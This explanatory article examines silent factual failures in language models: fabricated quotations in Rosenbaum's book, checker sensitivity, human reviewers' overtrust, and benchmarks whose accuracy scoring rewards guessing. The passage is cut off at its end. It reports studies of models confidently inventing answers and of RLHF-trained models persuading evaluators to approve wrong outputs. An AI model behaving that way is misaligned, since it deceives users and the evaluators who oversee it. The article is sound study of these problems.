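# Silent factual failures in language model evaluation, and how source checking and human review detect them

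## What a silent factual failure is

A silent factual failure is a false statement by a language model that no reader, test or monitoring system flags, so people accept it as correct. A language model is a computer program, trained on very large collections of writing, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models. They answer questions, summarise documents and draft prose, mostly well, but they also produce false statements that are as grammatical and sound as confident as the true ones. Material that a model invents is usually called a "hallucination". Silent failures are hard to find because nobody has reported them. The two main methods for detecting them are source checking, which compares a statement with documents outside the answer, and human review.

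### The Rosenbaum case

In May 2026, Steven Rosenbaum, a media entrepreneur who runs the nonprofit Sustainable Media Center, published *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI affects what people take to be true. He had worked on it for four years, and he disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used ChatGPT and Claude to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language. Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, wrote the foreword, and *Wired* ran an excerpt.

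Five days after publication, Ben Mullin, a media reporter at *The New York Times*, phoned him to ask for a citation for a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two days later the story was on the front page.

The newspaper asked the people named in the book about their quotations and published their replies in its report, which the Miami Herald also ran as *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*. Kara Swisher, a technology journalist, replied that she "never said that". Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist, found that two sentences credited to her book *How Emotions Are Made* are not in it. Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, had said the words attributed to her, but in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book Rosenbaum cited. Lee McIntyre, a philosopher of science, recognised only the first half of his quotation.

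The *Times* found more than half a dozen bad quotations in the sections it reviewed. Rosenbaum (2026) puts the full number at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, an essay for *Fortune*. Harbinger (2026) reports about 20 fabricated quotations in *Steven Rosenbaum*, the notes to a podcast interview with him. Both figures can be right if the remaining six or so were real words attributed to the wrong source, like Broussard's, but that is a guess.

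About 30 people worked on the book, according to Harbinger. Before it went to print, the manuscript went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and Rosenbaum describes editors and proofreaders who pushed back, asked questions and challenged citations. The early AI errors they caught were web links that led nowhere, false DOI numbers (the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers) and quotations with no source. Anyone who follows up such a reference finds the problem at once. An editor has much less reason to check a fluent sentence that cites a famous name and a real book.

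Probably nobody compared the final wording of these quotations with the sources, because a comparison would have shown that Barrett's two sentences are not in Barrett's book. Editors may still have checked facts; Rosenbaum's complaint is that the old standards of proofreading and fact-checking did not hold up. His account suggests two reasons why the errors were missed. Editors seem to have challenged what looked doubtful, and these quotations looked fine. The wording also changed during editing, when, he writes, the AI "fixed" some of the quotations. A quotation that was accurate in one round could therefore be wrong in the next, and an editor who had checked it early would have had no reason to check it again.

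Rosenbaum accepted responsibility, paid for a page-by-page correction and released a revised edition. According to Harbinger's summary, he now advises clicking every link a chatbot supplies and confirming that the exact quoted words are on the page.

### Two conditions

A factual failure is silent when the output is false and no signal of that reaches anyone who would act on it. Whether a failure is silent therefore depends on who sees the output. Swisher could have spotted her fake quotation at a glance, but an editor with no special knowledge of her work could not. The failure was silent while nobody who recognized the error had told the people who could fix the book, and it stopped being silent when a reporter started asking questions. If a program records a broken reference in a log file that no editor opens, the failure is still silent.

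Silent failure and hallucination overlap but are not the same. A made-up link that leads to an error page is a hallucination, but it isn't silent, because the first person to click it will notice. A model can also fail silently without hallucinating, for example by accurately copying an outdated population figure from an old almanac, which gives the reader a wrong number and no sign that it is wrong.

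An organisation that counts user complaints counts only the failures that users noticed. The public record has the same bias. In another case from 2026, *Did I Really Say That?*, an article in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes a European journalist who apologised for using AI to fabricate quotations. A Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, had become suspicious of a write-up of the magazine's work and contacted the magazine, so here too an outsider went to the people quoted. Two such cases are very little evidence of how common the problem is, because articles that no outsider suspected go unrecorded.

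Readers are not the only ones who can be fooled. Developers and buyers compare language models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the replies, usually by comparison with a reference answer, the answer that the test treats as correct. That gives a false statement three places to go unnoticed:

- **With the reader.** The consulting firm KPMG put out a major report on AI that was itself full of AI hallucinations, as Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*, reported.
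- **In the scoring.** A model answers "Canberra, the capital since 1901", and a program that looks only for the word "Canberra" gives full marks, although Australia's parliament sat in Melbourne until 1927.
- **In the reference answer.** A quiz from 2020 has Nur-Sultan as the capital of Kazakhstan, the city went back to the name Astana in 2022, and a model that gives the old name still scores the point.

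The Canberra and Kazakhstan questions are illustrations and do not come from a real benchmark. An error that a reader doesn't notice misleads that reader and sometimes many others. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments. An error that the scoring misses raises the model's score, and somebody may then choose the model because of it. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Some benchmarks are scored by a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output, and judge models miss errors too.

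### Claims, truth and faithfulness

Most answers are partly right, so judging a whole answer as right or wrong tends to work poorly. Checkers therefore judge individual claims. A claim is a single statement that someone can check as true or false independently of the rest of the answer.

Broussard's quotation shows why each claim in a sentence should be checked separately. A sentence that quotes her and cites *Artificial Unintelligence* makes a true claim, that she said these words, and a false one, that they are in that book. Whatever the quoted words assert about the world is a further claim and needs its own check. A reviewer who has to give the whole sentence one mark will either accept a false citation or reject a genuine quotation. Every part of the sentences attributed to Barrett failed. She told the *Times* that they were not in her book and that "they are also wrong" about emotions.

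Truth is also different from faithfulness. A claim is true if it matches the world, and faithful if it matches a supplied document, such as the article a model has to summarise or the web page it cites. A claim can easily be one without the other. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, an obscure website run by one person became a key source for chatbots' answers about the vote. *Where Truth Lies* (Chua, 2026) recounts that *The Washington Post* found errors on the site that had surfaced in those answers. The site's pages happened to suit language models, and it had no malicious purpose. Someone who compared such an answer with the page behind it would have found that they matched and passed the answer.

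The opposite problem is an answer that departs from its document. According to *When AI becomes the deceiver in the room*, an article about Rosenbaum's book, when he gives ChatGPT a transcript and asks for five good quotes, it too often returns quotes that are not in the transcript. An unfaithful answer can still be true. If a model summarises a report from 2020 and adds a correct figure from 2024, the summary is unfaithful even though the figure is right. Two teams checking that summary, one for truth and one for faithfulness, could count different numbers of errors without either making a mistake. Anyone who runs a check therefore has to decide beforehand which of the two to measure, and readers need to know which it was to interpret the results.

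A quotation can express a person's ideas correctly and still be false, because it also claims that the person wrote those exact words. McIntyre told the *Times* that the ideas in his flagged quotations were consistent with his work, and that the phrase he did not recognise might have been acceptable without the quotation marks.

### The four outcomes of a check

A checker is a program, judge model or person that decides whether a claim is true. Each claim is either true or false, and the checker either flags it or passes it, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. These numbers are made up but plausible.

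| | Checker flags the claim | Checker passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 70 (errors caught) | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Claim is true | 45 (false alarms) | 855 (correct passes) | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the checker flags:

sensitivity = errors caught ÷ (errors caught + misses) = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

Specificity is the share of correct claims that the checker passes:

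specificity = correct passes ÷ (correct passes + false alarms) = 855 ÷ 900 = 95%

Sensitivity and specificity are standard terms in medical testing, where sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom a test identifies. Some studies of AI checking count a correct answer, rather than an error, as the "positive" result. This swaps the two figures, so comparing numbers from different studies requires checking how each one defines "positive".

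Both figures are needed to describe a checker, because one that flags every claim has a sensitivity of 100% and is useless. Accuracy alone is not much more informative. The checker in the table classifies 925 of the 1,000 claims correctly, or 92.5%, but a checker who passed everything unread would score 90%.

The person running the check normally sees only the bottom row, which shows 115 flags and 885 passes. Following up the flags will separate the 70 real errors from the 45 false alarms. Hardly anyone follows up the passes, which include the 30 errors the checker missed, about one in every 30 claims it approved. If no later reader or test catches these errors, they are silent failures.

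Rosenbaum's 26 quotations are misses in this sense, but measuring his editors' sensitivity would also require a count of the bad quotations they removed before printing. Their sensitivity was 50% if they removed another 26, and 90% if they removed 234. The 4,000 tracked changes can't be used to calculate sensitivity because they measure how much the editors altered, not how much they overlooked. The editors were probably very good at catching dead links and much worse at catching fluent misquotations, so a single sensitivity figure would hide this difference and depend on how many of each they encountered.

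### Who the human reviewers are

A human reviewer is any person who checks outputs, and people do this under several job titles, with different amounts of time and authority.

An annotator is usually a paid worker who labels many items according to written instructions. An annotator given the Barrett passage and some pages of her book might mark the quotation "not supported" and go on to the next item. The label goes into a dataset or a benchmark score, often alongside other annotators' labels for the same item, and the annotator generally has no say in what happens to the passage.

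A professional fact-checker given the same passage would search the whole book, perhaps write to Barrett, as the *Times* did, and then give a verdict with evidence. This is much slower, but it catches errors that no annotator could find from the supplied pages alone, such as a real quotation from a radio programme that is attributed to the wrong source. Subject experts can recognise a wrong statement in their own field without looking it up. Barrett saw immediately that the sentences misdescribed how emotions work.

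A moderator decides whether to pass an output, correct it, withhold it or send it to an expert. The word is familiar from social media, but the job exists wherever someone reviews a model's output before it reaches readers. A moderator may have an annotator's label or a fact-checker's findings to rely on, but often has only the text, with more outputs waiting in the queue. If a moderator misses an error, a false claim reaches readers, whereas an annotator's miss makes a measurement slightly wrong. A moderator who raises a false alarm delays a correct output.

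In practice one person may do several of these jobs. Glenn Kessler fact-checked politicians for nearly 15 years. *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line* (Kessler, 2026) announces his news publication, in which some articles will begin as AI-generated text that experienced journalists edit and verify. Those journalists will have to fact-check each claim and then, as moderators, decide whether the article is fit to publish.

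## Why readers do not notice wrong answers

A person who reads a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject has little to judge it by except how well it reads, how long and detailed it is, whether it includes hedges like "probably", and the confidence level it states. Many users rely on such signs. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 58% of those who had encountered hallucinations named poor content quality as the main way to spot them. This method misses any false answer that looks just like a true one, however carefully the user reads.

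### Visible cues in 3,019 answers

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested this on the language model that Apple builds into its devices and opens to outside app developers. With about 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), it is small enough to run on the device. Usually nobody moderates its output before the user sees it.

The researchers collected 3,019 short answers that the model gave with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. Only 858 were right. Of the 2,161 wrong answers, 108 were replies to questions with a false premise, such as "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" (an invented example; she won two). For each answer, the researchers measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specific detail and the stated confidence. They trained a classifier to predict from these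 features alone whether an answer was right.

They scored the classifier by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and see whether the classifier gives the right one the higher score:

AUROC = probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one (ties count half)

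A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1. This classifier scored 0.548 and a more flexible one scored 0.566, so they would correctly order about 55 and 57 out of 100 such pairs. The margin of error for the first score, 0.525 to 0.571, excludes 0.5, so there is a slight signal, but it is far too weak to use. Both scores fall below the 0.60 that Pandey and colleagues set as the minimum for a useful filter, and they call the result equivalent to chance.

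Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help either. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and predicted correctness slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.47). The model sometimes declines to answer, but users can't rely on it to do so when it should. It declined 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, yet confidently made up answers to 69% of the false-premise questions.

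These rates come from one small model, and the researchers did not record which version they tested. Three other small models scored between 0.54 and 0.64 on the same test, so their errors were also hard to see, though somewhat less so for the model that scored 0.64. Short answers leave little room for cues, and a long essay might contain more. The test used a classifier that looked at features of the answers, with no human readers. A reader who knows the subject has knowledge that the classifier lacked.

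### Asking the same question five times

Asking the same question repeatedly did work. A language model normally picks each word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can produce different answers. These answers tend to vary more when the model has no firm basis for them. Pandey and colleagues therefore drew five answers to each question and had the program give no answer when the five disagreed too much. Agreement among the five had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia questions and 0.79 on school mathematics problems. The best signal from a single answer was its length, which had an AUROC of 0.68 on the mathematics problems but only 0.51 on the trivia questions.

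On 76 false-premise questions, confident inventions fell from 75.0% to 2.6%, and the program abstained on 97.4%. That is close to ideal, because such questions have no right answer to lose. Ordinary factual questions were more expensive. Accuracy among the answers given rose from 42.7% to 82.8%, but the program answered only 28.2% of the questions. There were 103 questions, so the percentages convert to these counts:

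| | One answer per question | Five answers, abstaining on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers given | 59 | 5 |
| No answer | 0 | 74 |

The method flagged 54 of 59 errors (a sensitivity of about 92%) and passed 24 of 44 correct answers (a specificity of about 55%). It withheld answers to 72% of the questions, including 20 answers that were correct. Each query also takes five times the computation, which on a phone uses more battery and makes the user wait longer. A developer can loosen the threshold to show more answers, but this also lets more errors through. The strict setting may well suit a medical app, but people would probably stop using a quiz app that left that many questions unanswered.

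### Errors that come back every time

Five of the 59 errors went undetected. Repetition exposes an error only if the model gives a different answer at least once. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p each time, the chance that five independent samples all contain that error is p⁵. For p = 0.5 this is 3%, so disagreement nearly always reveals the problem. For p = 0.95 it is 77%, and for p = 0.99 it is 95%. Drawing more samples helps less as p approaches 1, and doesn't help at all when p is 1. A model that has learned a common misconception from its training text will repeat it as consistently as a fact.

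*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated self-consistent errors from errors that varied between samples, using four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the original wrong answer. A standard method that measures how much the samples differ in meaning had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on the errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Some drop follows from the definition, since samples that all agree have no differences to measure. The more useful finding is that methods based on the model's word probabilities or internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors.

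Nobody seems to have repeated the 15-feature test on the largest models of 2026. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examines a related question, whether a model is more likely to be right when its repeated answers agree. In the study, 53 participants in a graduate computing course each asked OpenAI's models hard questions and collected 50 answers per question. One set of questions came from GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science with four options per question. With gpt-4.1, at least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the runs, and in 48% of those runs the agreed answer was wrong. The majority answer was wrong in 52% of all runs, so high agreement was hardly any evidence that an answer was right.

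Ding also ran a small check on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, collecting ten answers to each of 48 questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those agreed answers were wrong, compared with 42% overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, did better, with 20% of its high-agreement answers wrong. So the value of agreement varies between models and doesn't simply grow with price or size. Some answers counted as wrong may be right, because Ding found a few questions whose official answer looks mistaken. Stronger models have come out since, and they probably make fewer errors on these questions.

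Errors are rarer on easier material, but they still repeat. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 97.4% of an official law school admission test correctly. The leading models got few questions wrong, and they got those wrong identically in all five samples.

Asking a different model may help. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Ding's results are less encouraging. Of the 12 questions that gpt-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option on six. The two results are hard to compare because models are much more likely to match by chance on a question with three wrong options than on an open question. A second model will catch some repeated errors, but two models that agree may have learned the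 same mistake.

### What readers believe

Developers can sample a model five times, but most readers have to judge a single answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Its 301 American participants each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60 for all three models tested, only slightly better than Pandey and colleagues' classifier, although the models, questions and answer formats were different.

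The models' internal probabilities, which a model computes while choosing its words, did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. They differ from the confidence a model states when asked. The models' answers therefore left out useful information about uncertainty that the models had already computed. When Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose hedging matched the internal probability ("I am not sure" for low, "I am sure" for high), people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers do pay attention to hedging, but ordinary answers don't hedge in the right places.

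Participants also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare sentence of the form "I am sure that the answer is A". Longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence). The three models tested (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now old, but the result about length concerns human readers, who have changed less than the models have.

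### Experiments with planted errors

Several experiments from 2026 deliberately gave people wrong advice and counted how many followed it. This is closer to ordinary use than asking people to estimate a probability, because users have to decide whether to use an answer.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, let people consult a chatbot while solving problems, and secretly controlled whether it was right. Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, that about 80% of those who opened the chat in the first experiment followed its wrong advice. Over 90% followed its correct advice, so people did distinguish between the two, but only slightly. People solved about 46% of the problems without help, 71% with a correct chatbot, and 31% with a faulty one. Across 1,372 participants, people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of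 the time and overruled it 19.7%, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*.

People who doubt an answer can say they don't know, but access to a chatbot can make them less willing to do so. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) gave 3,132 people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without the chatbot declined 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

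Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether people would take more care if mistakes cost them money, paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one. Participants consulted the chatbot a little less often, and their correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, still well below the 33% achieved by people who had the same incentive and no chatbot. Larger stakes might have more effect, since the sums were small and the questions were about film trivia rather than something like medicine. In the last experiment, the advice appeared unrequested, as AI summaries do above search results. Participants declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the advice.

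*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant of these studies to silent failures. Participants answered reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told which answer to argue for. The assistant had a record of always being right with some participants and always being wrong with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Participants who never learned the answers showed no sign of telling the two assistants apart. The reliable one persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

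A silent failure gives the user no sign that the answer was wrong, so the user has no reason to trust the model less and will trust the next wrong answer just as much.

### Experts and links

Even experts often miss errors unless something prompts them to check. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers reviewed answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination. One caught a faulty citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. They found more errors once they had a list of types to look for. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues saw evaluators rely more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

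A small counterexample comes from an emergency department. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. One error is too few to give a rate, but the result is consistent with the rest of the evidence, because the physicians presumably had the facts of the case to compare with the draft, while most readers of a chatbot's answer have nothing comparable.

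Readers could find errors by opening the cited sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports a nationally representative British study by the polling firm Ipsos. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one of the media links in a response, compared with 34% for Google searches with an AI summary and 37% for Google's AI Mode. These figures are stated intentions, not recorded clicks, and cover only links to media sites. Readers who open a page may also not compare it with the answer. Rosenbaum's misquotation of Barrett cited a real book, so a reader who checked only that the book exists would have been reassured.

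### Training on human approval

If people approve convincing errors, training on their approval might make errors more convincing. The usual technique for this kind of training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

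Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out to measure the effect. They trained two models of 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Then 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their wrong outputs:

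| Task | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

An evaluator who guesses between two options will approve half of the wrong answers. The evaluators did only slightly better than guessing before the training, and clearly worse after it. Wen and colleagues describe invented statistics that persuaded evaluators, and faulty programs that passed every test the students thought of.

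Later work undermined the explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. They fixed both problems for the general reward model, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, as it had in the original.

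Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human study. The original approval rates therefore still measure what hurried people accept from a model that has learned to argue without the facts, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. The mechanism remains plausible, and Chandna and colleagues accept it in principle, but the 24-point increase is not a reliable estimate of the usual effect.

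### Whether better models solve the problem

People may check answers less as models improve, even if better models leave fewer errors to miss. Axios wrote in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, "If AI becomes accurate enough often enough, people might stop fact-checking altogether".

Suppose a model gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and readers accept 8 of those, roughly the rate in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. If a better model gets 4 wrong, at most 4 errors can go unnoticed, even if readers stop checking. If it gets 9 wrong and readers stop checking, all 9 go unnoticed, which is worse than 8. Complacency can therefore outweigh a small improvement but not a large one. Readers catch so few errors to begin with that checking less makes little difference, so the objection is mostly right when errors are counted per answer.

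It is weaker for the total harm, because people who trust a model more will probably ask it more questions and act on its answers in more serious matters. The evidence that accuracy increases trust is also less direct than the usual reply suggests. In one experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly, against 82.3% otherwise, and inexperienced ones fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the deference came from them. Jones and colleagues found that reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw the assistant fail. If so, people keep their initial trust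 in a better model for longer because they see it fail less often.

The errors that remain may also be harder to detect automatically. In Tan and colleagues' comparison of open models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) found something similar by switching reasoning mode on and off in two Qwen3 models, of 8 and 32 billion parameters. In this mode, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to be identical with reasoning on. For the smaller model on one mathematics benchmark, the probability rose from 38% to 51%.

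Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. A developer who switches to a reasoning model will get fewer wrong answers, but sampling five times may catch a smaller fraction of them than before. The catch rate measured on the old model therefore no longer applies.

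## Why tests and judge models score wrong answers as correct

Developers who compare language models rarely read the answers. A program or a judge model marks thousands of them, and the developers look at the totals. False answers can pass because of the rule for adding up the marks, because the marker doesn't check the evidence behind an answer, or because a judge model fails to detect the error. When a model is part of a larger program, the software tests may not check the text it produces.

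### Accuracy and "I don't know"

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gets the other 40 wrong. Model B gets 5 wrong and replies "I don't know" to 35. Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, is 60% for both, although A gave eight times as many wrong answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 35 |
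| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 65% |
| Errors among answers given | 40% | 7.7% |
| Errors per question asked | 40% | 5% |

The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the three measures in the bottom rows. Accuracy alone doesn't show the difference between the models, and it gives B's developer a reason to make B worse. If B guesses at its 35 unanswered questions and gets 4 right, its accuracy rises to 64%, but its errors rise from 5 to 36.

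Real models can come close to this example. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of benchmarks from Google, one of which has 2,104 factual questions for models to answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 got 57.0% right, slightly more than its successor GPT-5, which got 55.7%. But o3 declined only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%, so o3 gave about 41 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 gave about 31. The leaderboard also publishes accuracy on attempted questions, where GPT-5 leads by 64.3% to 58.2%, but only accuracy on all questions counts towards a model's overall score.

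A model could score 100% for accuracy among attempted questions by answering one easy question and declining the rest. Anyone comparing models therefore needs to know how many questions each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and declined.

### The argument that tests reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that accuracy scores help hallucinations persist. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. In their account, some errors arise during the initial training on text, even if the text contains no mistakes. A model can learn spelling because the same patterns recur, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model, after this initial training, to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives.

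Later training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but accuracy scores favor guessing. If the model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores none. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a judge model mark replies out of 10. Its instructions allow 5 or 6 for a reply with factual errors but only 3 or 4 for one that doesn't help the user, so a confident wrong answer may still score higher than "I don't know".

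*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but deducting a tenth of a point per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini first. When both models were instructed always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its earlier score was lower because it declined more questions, not because it had less factual knowledge.

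### How large the penalty should be

The right penalty depends on how sure a model should be before it answers. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect:

average score for answering = p − (1 − p)L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) = t and solve for L:

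L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The 2025 paper gives 2 points for 75%, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects. With a 1-point penalty, model A from the example scores 20 and model B scores 55. With a 3-point penalty, A scores −60 and B scores 45.

Exams for people have used the same idea. The American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for each wrong answer until 2016, an example given in *Paper close reading*, a forum post about the 2025 paper. The formula gives a threshold of 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the chance of guessing right among five options, so a blind guess gained nothing on average.

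Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to include the penalty for wrong answers in each question, because a model can't adjust to a rule it hasn't been given. They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, along with a safeguard that draws two answers and abstains if they disagree. When the questions didn't include the scoring rule, the safeguard cut Grok 4's wrong answers from about 47% to 15%, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 36%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is little evidence about abstention, because the researchers changed the safeguard in that case to choose the better of the two answers.

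### Whether models respond to penalties

All four of those models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the safeguard, each still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. Each would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question.

Other tests found that models responded less to penalties for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) put 1,273 medical questions to 11 models under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained. On harder science questions, GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 4.9% to 20.8% when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering as penalties rose, even when instructed to use their own confidence to decide.

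A model may also abstain more often for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. With a stated threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions on average. An extra line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. A tester who looked only at the abstention rate would have concluded that the models were following the threshold rule, when they were responding to the mention of abstaining.

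Developers can also use the formula as a reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier, unsuccessful attempts to train one model to follow any threshold a user sets.

*Paper close reading* challenges the claim that benchmarks cause hallucinations to persist by asking why the leading closed models hallucinate much less than they used to while their benchmark scores keep rising. The post tests newer models on the 2025 paper's opening question about Kalai's birthday. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they didn't know, while DeepSeek's model still invented dates until the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. The post also names a separate cause, graders who reward false answers because they can't spot them. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, and cites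 a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's public summary of its research, accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but says that they set the wrong incentives. Arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but how much of the remaining hallucination it explains is unknown. A tester can still apply the penalty, since it separates model A from model B whether or not it changes how they behave.

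### Right answers with wrong evidence

Grading only the final answer doesn't show how the model reached it. Suppose someone asks an agent, a model that works through a task in steps with tools such as web search, when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. It could reply "1932", cite a page about London's Lambeth Bridge and get full marks, because both bridges opened that year. The citation is useless to a reader, and the same mistake would probably produce a wrong answer about another bridge.

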